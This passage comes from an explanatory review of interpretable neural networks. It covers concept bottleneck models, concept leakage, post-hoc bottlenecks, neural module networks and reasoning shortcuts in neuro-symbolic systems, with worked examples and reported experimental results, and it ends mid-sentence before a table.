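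Finzel and colleagues consider the results strong support for their rules overall, with these exceptions. That is reasonable for the Picasso faces, but their comparison lacks a control that switches off the same number of other relevant filters. The training rules for those faces involve 44 filters, and removing any 44 relevant filters might do similar damage. The unchanged score for teapots is also ambiguous, because the network may use the "spout" filter but have other filters that carry the same information. Removing it would then make no difference, even though the rule was partly right.

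## Can a network be made to decide through named concepts?

Finzel and colleagues fitted their teapot rules to a network that was already trained. When they switched off every filter in the rules, the network still recognised teapots. A designer can avoid this mismatch between explanation and decision by making the network decide only from named concepts. Earlier researchers had tried this for recognising faces and animals. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to modern deep networks.

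### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into one score for each concept, and the second, f, turns the scores into an answer:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The final predictor, f, receives only the concept scores. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and add a term to the loss that penalises differences between each neuron's output and its concept label. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as the right answer, but new inputs need neither.

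They built such models for two tasks. The first was to grade osteoarthritis of the knee on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-rays for which radiologists had also assessed ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to tell apart 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The attribute labels contained many mistakes, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings.

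They trained the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** g learns from the concept labels, and f learns from the same labels rather than from g's scores.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, including their errors.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training.

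The table gives the errors on new images. The knee errors are root mean square errors, which show the typical size of a mistake, measured in grades. The standard network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from linear probes trained on its layers afterwards.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee signs | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
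| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

In the knee task, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data matched the standard network. In the bird task, the bottleneck raised the error by between two and seven percentage points. A network that predicted the bird attributes as a side task, without passing its decision through them, had a species error of only 16.2 per cent, which shows that the increase came from forcing the decision through the attribute scores and not from the attribute labels.

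Probes, which search for concepts in a network that has already been trained, recovered the knee signs and bird attributes much less accurately than the bottlenecks did. So when designers know in advance which concepts they want, it helps to teach the network those concepts during training.

A bottleneck can also make a network less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted cut-out birds onto new scenes, using one type of scene for each species, and then changed which scene went with which species for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of images, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. Species with many different backgrounds share attributes such as black wings, so the background doesn't reliably predict those attributes. But the bottleneck models' error rate is still high, and the researchers warn that a different set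 of concepts might not help.

### Correcting a score by hand

If a radiologist notices that the model has scored an artefact in the X-ray as a bone spur, she can replace that score and let f recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the true labels. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several such groups to produce a large gain.

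The experiments used a simulated expert that never made a mistake, rather than real radiologists or birdwatchers. The results show how much the models could gain from correct information, but not whether a busy doctor would supply it.

Corrections helped most in the independent models, because their second part had learned from true labels. In a joint X-ray model with λ set to only 0.01, replacing every score with its true value made the grades slightly worse. The second part must have been using information in those scores other than the signs they were named after.

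The form of the scores also affects how well corrections work. In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives raw scores that can take any value, so no particular number obviously means "yes, the wings are black". The researchers therefore used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they gave f probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent. On the knees, a simpler, linear f benefited less from corrections, and the researchers could not explain why.

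Correcting a score does not change the patient's condition. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling is a good sign of arthritis but does not cause it, so entering "no swelling" may lower the predicted grade even though reducing the swelling would not cure the disease. The bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends only on the scores. This establishes that the network uses the scores causally, but leaves open whether each score contains only the concept it is named after.

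### Concept leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by leaving only one sign in the bottleneck of the knee model. For comparison, they trained a predictor that received only the true value of that sign. Its error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the sign. The joint models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten signs. The number that was supposed to measure one sign therefore carried most of the network's information about the knee.

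This is concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms, using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Task leakage means that a score is more informative about the answer Y than the true concept is:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Leakage between concepts is defined by the same inequality, with another concept Cⱼ in place of Y. For instance, a "wing colour" score might contain more information about beak shape than the bird's actual wing colour does.

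Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, which rewards g for putting anything useful into the scores, and recommended independent training. Their independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as the predictors that received the true sign, and did slightly better for six of the ten signs. Either some information still leaked, or the network's scores were less noisy than the radiologists' labels.

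Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that scores can leak information even when g learns nothing about the task. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained g to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze g and trained f to decide from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The right score for both concepts was "no" for every image, so f should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

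The scores varied slightly but regularly from image to image and were never exactly "no", because a network that draws a boundary between "yes" and "no" also outputs how far each input lies from it. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images differ most, and that direction alone is enough to tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the effect geometrically, as a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions that preserves some of its structure.

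If that is the cause, meaningless concepts should leak as well. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and treated each as a concept, "true" on one side and "false" on the other. They then predicted whether a digit was odd or even, using either the true-or-false labels (hard concepts) or a network's graded scores for those concepts (soft concepts).

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
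|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that used all the pixels reached 99 per cent accuracy. Soft scores leak more than hard labels, but even 100 hard labels give far better accuracy than guessing. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts are relevant. In Mahinpei and colleagues' medical example, a score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease very well even in a dataset where tremors and the disease are hardly related.

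Low concept error doesn't rule this out either. Margeloiu and colleagues produced saliency maps for the bird models and found that the "wing pattern" scores depended on the whole bird, and that the "leg colour" scores did not depend on the legs. This was true of both the independent and the joint models. The majority vote may be part of the reason. Once it has labelled all crows as having black wings, a network can get "black wings" right by recognising a crow, whether or not the wings are visible. The researchers suspect that saliency methods may be unsuited to bottlenecks, so the maps are weaker evidence than the single-sign models.

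### Attempts to stop the leak

Of the remedies with measured results, independent training helps the most. It brought the single-sign models back to about the level of the true signs and made corrections more effective, but its error on the birds was 24.0 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the joint model.

Rounding scores to yes or no also reduces leakage, as the table of random concepts suggests, but much remains when there are many concepts. Squeezing the scores between 0 and 1 reduces it too, but less. In an artificial task from Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5 per cent accuracy, unrestricted scores with 95.9 per cent, and squeezed scores with 89.5 per cent.

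Another idea is to add unlabelled neurons to hold the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues generated points with three independent coordinates, x, y and z, and asked whether at least two were positive. The labelled concepts were "x is positive" and "y is positive". When these agree, they determine the answer, and when they disagree, it depends on z, so the two concepts alone allow at most 75 per cent accuracy. A joint model with two scores was right over 90 per cent of the time because both scores also carried information about z. The researchers then added a third, unlabelled neuron, hoping it would carry that information instead. It did so only in some runs, and the two named scores still carried information about z.

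They also tested concept whitening, which rotates a layer so that each concept has its own axis and removes the correlations between axes. On a task with digits, they could still predict each of three concepts from every axis they examined. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In this design, the next layer also receives a whole map of activations for each concept, but the usual purity test checks only a single summary number.

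### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. If a model's list of concepts for classifying animals omits "scales", the model can't identify reptiles from those concepts, however accurate their scores are. Real lists nearly always omit something, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. In experiments on the bird photographs, reducing the number of concepts hurt independent models more than joint ones. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and responds properly to corrections, and proposes encouraging it by training the model to also minimise the error in its answer when all the concepts have been corrected.

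In the task with three coordinates, the model with two scores could exceed 75 per cent only because of leakage. But somebody who reads "x is positive, y is not" for two points cannot tell why the model answered yes for one and no for the other. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The two concepts can't fully explain the correct answers, which partly depend on z, but they do account for every answer a model without leakage gives, including the wrong ones. A user who wants good predictions and the ability to correct them may accept benign leakage, but a user who wants to know the model's reasons loses some of them.

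Concept embeddings go further in the same direction by giving each concept a vector instead of a single number. In concept embedding models, the network computes two vectors from the input for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the probability p that the concept is present determines the mixture:

ĉ = p ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) ĉ⁻

A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. The vectors can hold details that the labels omit, which improves accuracy when the list of concepts is short. However, both vectors depend on the input, so even after the correction, the chosen vector carries information beyond what its name describes.

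### Layers that produce rules

A bottleneck with accurate concept scores may still combine them in an unreadable way, since f can itself be a neural network. Logic Explained Networks address this by taking concept scores as inputs and training the layers above them to ignore most of the concepts. If a class depends on only three concepts, there are eight combinations of "yes" and "no". A program can list the combinations that lead to the class and simplify them into one rule for the whole class, such as "gull if white AND webbed feet AND NOT long neck". But the rule uses rounded scores, so it only approximates the network, and researchers have to measure its fidelity, as with the rules extracted from filters.

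Deep Concept Reasoner builds a rule for each input. Small networks use the concept embeddings to determine which concepts the rule includes and whether each should be present or absent. The model then applies the rule to the concept scores, so the rule it displays is the one it used. This keeps much of the capacity of embeddings, but the embeddings can still influence the answer through the choice of rule. Two inputs with identical scores may therefore get different rules for reasons that the named concepts don't capture. Other systems avoid this by fixing the rules before training.

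### Bottlenecks for finished networks

All these models need concept labels for the task's own training data, which few datasets have. A post-hoc bottleneck doesn't need these labels. It keeps the trained network frozen, adds a layer that turns the network's activations into concept scores, and trains a small classifier on those scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examines the two usual ways of learning the scores.

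When the task's own pictures have no concept labels, one option is to find a direction for each concept in an auxiliary dataset with plenty of labels, such as Broden, and apply those directions to the task. The other is to have a vision-language model label the task's pictures. Label-free bottlenecks use CLIP to measure how similar a picture is to a phrase like "yellow belly". A later design uses Grounding DINO, which searches a picture for any object named in words, and counts a concept as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence.

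Published post-hoc bottlenecks are often nearly as accurate as the original networks, and their designers have cited this as evidence of success. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the procedure with random directions in place of concepts, using three collections of photographs, including the birds, and an artificial set of coloured shapes. As they added random directions, accuracy rose towards that of the original network, and bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

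A layer with two neurons is enough to see why. Let their activations be a₁ and a₂, and define two scores:

wing = a₁ + a₂, beak = a₁ − a₂

The names are arbitrary. A classifier that receives only these scores can recover both activations:

a₁ = (wing + beak) / 2, a₂ = (wing − beak) / 2

If the original network's score for "sparrow" was 2a₁ − a₂, substituting gives 0.5 × wing + 1.5 × beak, which equals the original score for every picture. For example, when a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, the original score is 6 − 1 = 5. The "wing" score is 4 and the "beak" score is 2, so the new formula also gives 2 + 3 = 5. The bottleneck is as accurate as the network, and a reader would conclude from its weights that the beak matters three times as much as the wing.

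Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that this works for larger layers under three conditions:

1. The activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, so that a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the columns of U are the directions of the subspace.
2. The rest of the original network is linear, apart from the last step that turns its scores into probabilities.
3. The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is a function that can be reversed, or no function at all.

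The activations can then be recovered exactly:

a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c)

σ⁻¹ undoes σ, and (PU)⁺, the pseudoinverse of PU, recovers z from PUz. Feeding the recovered activations to the end of the original network gives the original answer. If a layer has 512 neurons but its activations vary in only 40 dimensions, 40 random scores are enough to recover the activations.

Real activations don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, but there is evidence that they lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on an existing theorem, which implies that enough random scores will approximately preserve the distances between activations. The number required grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface but only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. In their experiments, the reconstruction error fell steadily as they added random scores, as this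 account predicts.

### Measuring the scores directly

Since accuracy on the task proves so little, Schmalwasser and colleagues evaluate the concept scores themselves. They call a set of scores "faithful" if its expected error against the true concepts, on the task's own data, is as low as possible. Faithfulness in this sense is label accuracy, which is distinct from fidelity, causal use and leakage. In one of their tests, the classifier exploited leaked information even though the concept scores were perfect.

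The researchers used the artificial pictures because their true concepts are known. Each picture shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and the classifier must identify which of 36 kinds it is. The researchers learned the concept scores from different sources and trained a classifier on each set. They then replaced each classifier with the correct rule for turning true concepts into kinds of object. If the scores represent the concepts they are named after, this rule should identify the objects correctly.

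| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy of the concepts | Accuracy with the trained classifier | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task pictures, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
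| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, even where the concepts are nearly useless. With labels from Grounding DINO, the correct rule is barely better than guessing, which would be right one time in 36. Average accuracy over concepts can also mislead. That model gets 85 per cent of its concept scores right, but the detector rarely found any of the concepts, and "absent" is usually correct because most concepts are absent from any one picture.

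#### A change of pictures

The abstract patterns failed because of covariate shift, a difference between the pictures used to learn a concept and those in the task. "Striped" means the same in both, but stripes that fill the whole picture produce different activations from stripes on a small square. A bound from the theory of domain adaptation limits the damage:

E_task ≤ E_aux + ½d + Ω + λ

E_task and E_aux are the concept errors on the task and on the auxiliary data. Ω allows for the limited number of examples, and λ is the lowest combined error that any one set of scores could achieve on both. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat Ω as constant and λ as negligible, which leaves the divergence d as the quantity to measure. To estimate it, they train a classifier to tell auxiliary pictures from task pictures by their activations. If it is wrong in a share ε of cases, then

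d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

The measure d is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it is never wrong. When d is 2, ½d is already 1, the largest error a yes-or-no concept can have, so the bound is uninformative. The measure is more useful for ranking auxiliary datasets. Across pairs of the artificial datasets, its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9. For Broden and the bird photographs it was above 0.85, though comparing two datasets is a small test. It is also practical because it needs no concept labels for the task.

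#### Mistakes with a pattern

Labels from a vision-language model avoid the change of pictures but contain errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for a linear concept layer, the errors do no harm if they satisfy the following condition for every concept k and neuron j:

E[(c̃ₖ(x) − cₖ(x)) aⱼ(x)] = 0

The bracket is the error in the label, +1 for a concept wrongly reported and −1 for one missed. E is the average over all pictures. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for two pictures of water and 0 for everything else. If the labeller wrongly reports a boat in one and misses a boat in the other, the products are +1 and −1, which cancel out. If it reports a boat wherever there is water and neither picture contains one, both products are +1, and the concept layer will learn to treat water as evidence of a boat.

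The result for random label noise in the table supports this. The concept scores were still 98 per cent accurate when a quarter of the labels were noisy.

To detect harmful errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues measure both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations. The errors of all three vision-language models were correlated with particular neurons, on both the artificial pictures and the birds, while random errors were not. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so the researchers prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. But the correct rule succeeded only 4 per cent of the time in Grounding DINO's bottleneck, so differences this small aren't enough on their own to rank labellers.

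Their geometric measure, the cosine similarity between a learned concept direction and the direction learned from true labels, has a similar weakness. As expected, it fell from 0.96 for task pictures to 0.47 for abstract patterns. But it was only 0.02 for the scores learned from noisy labels, even though those scores were almost always right. The test with the correct rule is the most convincing of the four, but it requires true concepts and a known rule, which real tasks seldom have. The three vision-language models had also learned mainly from photographs, so results on plain shapes against a white background may understate their ability.

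### Choosing a few concepts out of thousands

If neither accuracy nor automatic labels can vouch for the names, somebody has to check them, and that is only practical if there are few. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, describe a way to build small bottlenecks without any concept labels. They begin with a frozen network, a sparse autoencoder that supplies thousands of unnamed features, and an ordinary opaque classifier trained on the same network, which they call the teacher. AnyBottle then selects features one at a time:

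1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with the features chosen so far, and calculate the remainder R that they fail to explain.
2. Take the inputs with the largest remainders and find the patches that influenced the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. List the features that are active in those patches.
4. Add the one whose activations cⱼ best match the remainder, with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖.
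5. Retrain the small classifier and repeat until it is close enough to the teacher or stops improving.

On a set of ten easy image classes, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws. In the last step, an automated agent proposes a name for each selected feature and can test the name by generating or editing pictures, for instance to find out whether the feature responds to a colour or a shape.

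Training repeatedly cuts off the list of features at a random point, so the final classifier also learns to work with any number of them, taken in the order of selection. It can stop adding features as soon as it is confident. It needed only two concepts to identify a gorilla with 90 per cent confidence, but 14 to identify a polar bear in a difficult picture with 95 per cent confidence.

AnyBottle matched or exceeded its teacher on four of six image datasets and came within two percentage points on the other two. On five of the six, it used between 16 and 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on all the active features. On the sixth, skin lesions, it needed 135 concepts to reach 90 per cent of its final accuracy, and its full set included half the active features. For sorting news stories by topic, 94 concepts gave 90.4 per cent accuracy, the same as 31,477 features. The selected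 features also had higher naming scores on average, 0.47 compared with 0.33.

The bottleneck would keep much of this accuracy even with poorly chosen concepts. When Stammer and colleagues picked features at random, it needed 231 concepts on average instead of 145 and was 2.1 points below the teacher instead of 0.4. Selection clearly helps, mainly by shortening the list, but a random list still does fairly well, as in the experiments with random directions.

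Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage is limited because each concept is a single number rather than an embedding. But they don't measure leakage, and Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts were also single numbers, a hundred of which conveyed most of the information that the pixels did. There are also doubts about whether the sparse autoencoder features AnyBottle uses correspond to anything in the network. And because AnyBottle chooses features for their agreement with the teacher, it will reproduce any spurious cue the teacher relies on. The researchers point out that such a cue is easier to notice among a few dozen named concepts than among thousands. That depends on the names being right, and the researchers haven't yet had people check them.

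## What do networks learn when the logical rules are fixed in advance?

A concept bottleneck has to learn how its concepts combine into an answer. Sometimes people already know the rule, as with addition or the traffic code, and can write it into a program. The network then only has to recognise the concepts. Researchers call this combination of network and program neuro-symbolic. Unlike a rule learned after training, the written rule is part of the system, so nobody has to check whether it matches the decision. But training usually supplies only the right answers, without concept labels, so the network has to learn from them what a 7 or a pedestrian looks like.

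### One question in two systems

Suppose a picture shows a red rubber cube, a grey metal sphere to its right and a blue metal cube further to the right. The question is "What colour is the cube to the left of the sphere?"

A neural module network answers by assembling a network for this particular question out of small reusable networks, called modules. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the idea in *Neural Module Networks* (2016) and used a grammatical parser to choose the arrangement. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, trained a network to predict it from the question. Here the arrangement might be

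```
describe[colour]( and( find[cube], relocate[left of]( find[sphere] ) ) )
```

1. The module find[sphere] produces an attention map, a grid of weights that should be high where the sphere is.
2. The module relocate[left of] turns this into a map with high weights to the left of the sphere.
3. The module find[cube] highlights both cubes.
4. The module "and" takes the smaller of the two weights at every position, which leaves only the left cube highlighted.
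5. The module describe[colour] collects the image features at the highlighted positions and selects "red".

The Berkeley team in the DARPA program used this approach. Gunning and Aha cite Hu and colleagues as the source of the team's "explicit structural interpretation". A user can read the arrangement of modules and inspect the map after each step. However, the modules learn from the final answers, so their training doesn't require find[sphere] to highlight a sphere.

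Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, separated perception from reasoning more strictly. One network turns the picture into a table of objects:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Material | Distance from left edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | red | rubber | 2 |
| 2 | sphere | grey | metal | 5 |
| 3 | cube | blue | metal | 8 |

Another network translates the question into a program, which ordinary code runs on the table. The code selects the spheres (object 2), finds everything to the left (object 1), keeps the cubes (still object 1) and looks up the colour (red). The system correctly answered 99.8 per cent of the questions in CLEVR, a test about computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The code receives only the table and the program, so a reader can trace a wrong answer to a wrong entry in the table or a wrong step in the program. But the network that fills in the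 table has to learn from pictures with labelled objects.

The *Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* of Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) doesn't need those labels. It represents every object and every concept as a vector, treats their similarity as the probability that the concept applies, and runs the program on these probabilities. It learned from pictures, questions and answers, beginning with simple questions, and reached 98.9 per cent accuracy on CLEVR. Questions like "What colour is the cube?" make the concepts easier to learn because the answer names a concept, so a system that confused red with blue would answer wrongly. Many other tasks never require the system to name a concept.

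### Do modules do what their names say?

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) checks the intermediate steps of module networks on two tasks. In one, the network decides whether a sentence, such as a claim that two dogs are touching a food dish, is true of a pair of photographs. In the other, it reads a paragraph and answers questions that require steps like counting or comparing. The researchers compared the outputs of individual modules with correct outputs they had collected, such as boxes around all the dogs for find[dogs].

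On the photographs, a standard module network answered correctly about 71 per cent of the time, but its modules' outputs had an F1 score of only about 0.1 against the correct outputs, where 1 is a perfect match. The network was reaching its answers in a different way from the one its arrangement of modules suggested.

One cause was a counting module flexible enough to make up for bad inputs. Another was that the word representations came from a model that had read the whole sentence. The vector for "dogs" could therefore already contain information about the food dish, so find[dogs] could do the work of a later module. Subramanian and colleagues used a simpler counting module, removed the context from the word representations and trained the modules beforehand on labelled objects. Together, these changes made the modules much more faithful, in the sense that their outputs matched the labels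 more closely. The F1 score rose to nearly 0.5, still only about half of a perfect score, while accuracy fell to about 69 per cent.

### Adding two handwritten digits

Researchers have studied the same problem most closely in a much simpler task, where the system sees two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. It learns from pairs of images labelled only with the sum. DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines a digit-reading network with the logical rule y = a + b. The network gives a probability for each possible digit in each image, and the program adds up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that produce a given sum:

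P(y | x₁, x₂) = Σ p(a | x₁) p(b | x₂), over all a and b with a + b = y

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 6. There are four possible pairs:

| Pair | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 3, 6 | 9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 8, 5 | 13 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
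| 8, 6 | 14 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The system answers 8. Training adjusts the network to increase the logarithm of the probability of the correct sum. But nine pairs of digits add up to 8, and the label doesn't identify which pair is in the images. If the network had assigned a probability of 0.9 to the first image being a 2 and 0.8 to the second being a 6, the sum 8 would also have had a probability of 0.72. Training favours whichever pairs with the correct sum already have a high probability, so it can reinforce an early mistake.

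For other rules, the same formula sums over all combinations of concepts that agree with the answer. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact circuit instead of listing every combination. Two other systems appear in many of the same experiments. Semantic Loss uses the rules only during training, as a penalty on a network that predicts both concepts and answers. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

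### Right answers from wrong concepts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a set of concept predictions that doesn't match the true concepts but, under the given rules, fits the training answers as well as possible. More examples of the same kind or longer training therefore cannot correct it.

The main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light always stops correctly, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that the light is red. The explanation correctly describes how the system reached its decision, because the "red light" score did trigger the rule, but that score is misnamed. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during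 an emergency even when a pedestrian is in the road.

This differs from concept leakage, where a score carries more information about the answer than its name indicates. Here the score can be a plain yes or no that means the wrong thing. It also differs from satisfying a rule trivially. A network that never detects a pedestrian, for example, can't violate the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, a 2026 paper on both problems, treats trivial satisfaction as a separate failure that arises mainly when rules provide most of the supervision.

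Complete data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. XOR (exclusive or) is a rule whose answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, all four answers remain correct:

| True bits | Network's reading | XOR of the true bits | XOR of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
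| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are all the inputs there are, and the network gets every bit wrong.

In other tasks the rule would be strict enough if the data covered more cases. Suppose the training data for addition contains only the pair (0, 1) with the sum 1 and the pair (2, 3) with the sum 5. The network reads each image separately and must assign one digit to each of the four shapes. Two assignments fit the first pair, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. Six fit the second: 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 3 + 2, 4 + 1 and 5 + 0. So 2 × 6 = 12 assignments give perfect answers, and 11 of them are shortcuts.

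### Conditions that rule out shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues turned this kind of counting into a general formula. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α a possible way for the network to misread combinations, and β the rule that turns a combination into an answer. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The formula subtracts one to exclude the correct reading. It assumes that the input determines the concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and the network gives each combination a single reading. It shows that the number of wrong readings can be reduced by changing the rule, covering more combinations in the data, restricting which readings the network can learn, or adding a training objective that some wrong readings fail.

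The number of readings that fit the rules can be very large. If M combinations lead to the same answer and the network can reassign them freely, that answer contributes a factor of Mᴹ. In XOR, each of the two answers comes from two combinations, so 2² × 2² = 16 readings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In the addition task, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, which gives 10¹⁰ readings for that sum. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a network reads every pair that adds up to 10 as (8, 2) and never learns to read digits.

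The simplest condition for avoiding shortcuts is that each answer comes from only one combination of concept values. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for a pair of yes-or-no concepts, a and b. The rule y = 2a + b gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so a network that gets all four right must have the right concepts. The rule "a or b" gives the same answer for three of the combinations, so a network can confuse those three and still answer correctly. Few useful rules meet the condition, because most tasks have far fewer answers than combinations.

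A weaker condition on the rule is enough if the network classifies each image separately with the same weights. Such a network can't classify every pair with the sum 10 as (8, 2), since it would have to classify the two identical digits in (5, 5) differently. A theorem by Wang and colleagues (2023) then requires only that the rule give a different result for each value when all the inputs have that value. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums, but XOR doesn't, since 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

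For rules that pass, the theorem bounds the concept error by a constant times the k-th root of the answer error, where k is the number of images per example. The bound needs the root because misreading a digit may produce a wrong answer only when that digit appears in every position. If the network misreads one digit in a hundred, both digits in a pair may be wrong only once in ten thousand pairs. An answer error of 0.01 per cent can therefore accompany a concept error of about 1 per cent, and the guarantee weakens as the number of images per example grows.

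The counting formula leaves out networks that divide their probability between several readings. For DeepProbLog, if there are no shortcuts with a single fixed reading, there are none with mixtures either, because dividing probability between combinations with different answers always lowers the probability of the right answer. But if at least two fixed readings fit, there are infinitely many mixtures of them.

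*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that a task can have shortcuts even when no two concepts can trade places, because longer cycles can survive. In rock, paper, scissors, swapping rock and paper reverses the winner when they meet, so answers that name the winning player would expose the mistake. But a network that reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock gets the winner right every time. The same paper proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. For practical use, Marconato and colleagues describe a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts before training.

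### What the remedies achieve

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues first gave the systems every possible combination of concepts. They used digit addition and a three-bit version of XOR, in which the network received the true bits as input so that poor image recognition couldn't cause errors. They trained each system repeatedly until 30 networks gave nearly perfect answers. Between 83 and 100 per cent of the networks that could process all the inputs together had learned a shortcut, compared with none of those forced to process each input separately.

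The result for XOR depends on the number of bits. With three bits, flipping all of them changes the answer, so a network that treats every bit alike can't swap 0 and 1 and still answer correctly. With two bits it could, because flipping both leaves the answer unchanged. Processing the two bits separately would therefore leave one of the original 15 shortcuts.

Separate processing also fails when the data are incomplete. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then read even digits as odd ones and vice versa and still get every sum right. Marconato and colleagues tried three further remedies. Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the image from its concepts and a description of the handwriting. An entropy penalty encourages it to use all ten digits equally often. Concept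 labels give it the correct digit. The table shows the F1 score for the digits, in per cent.

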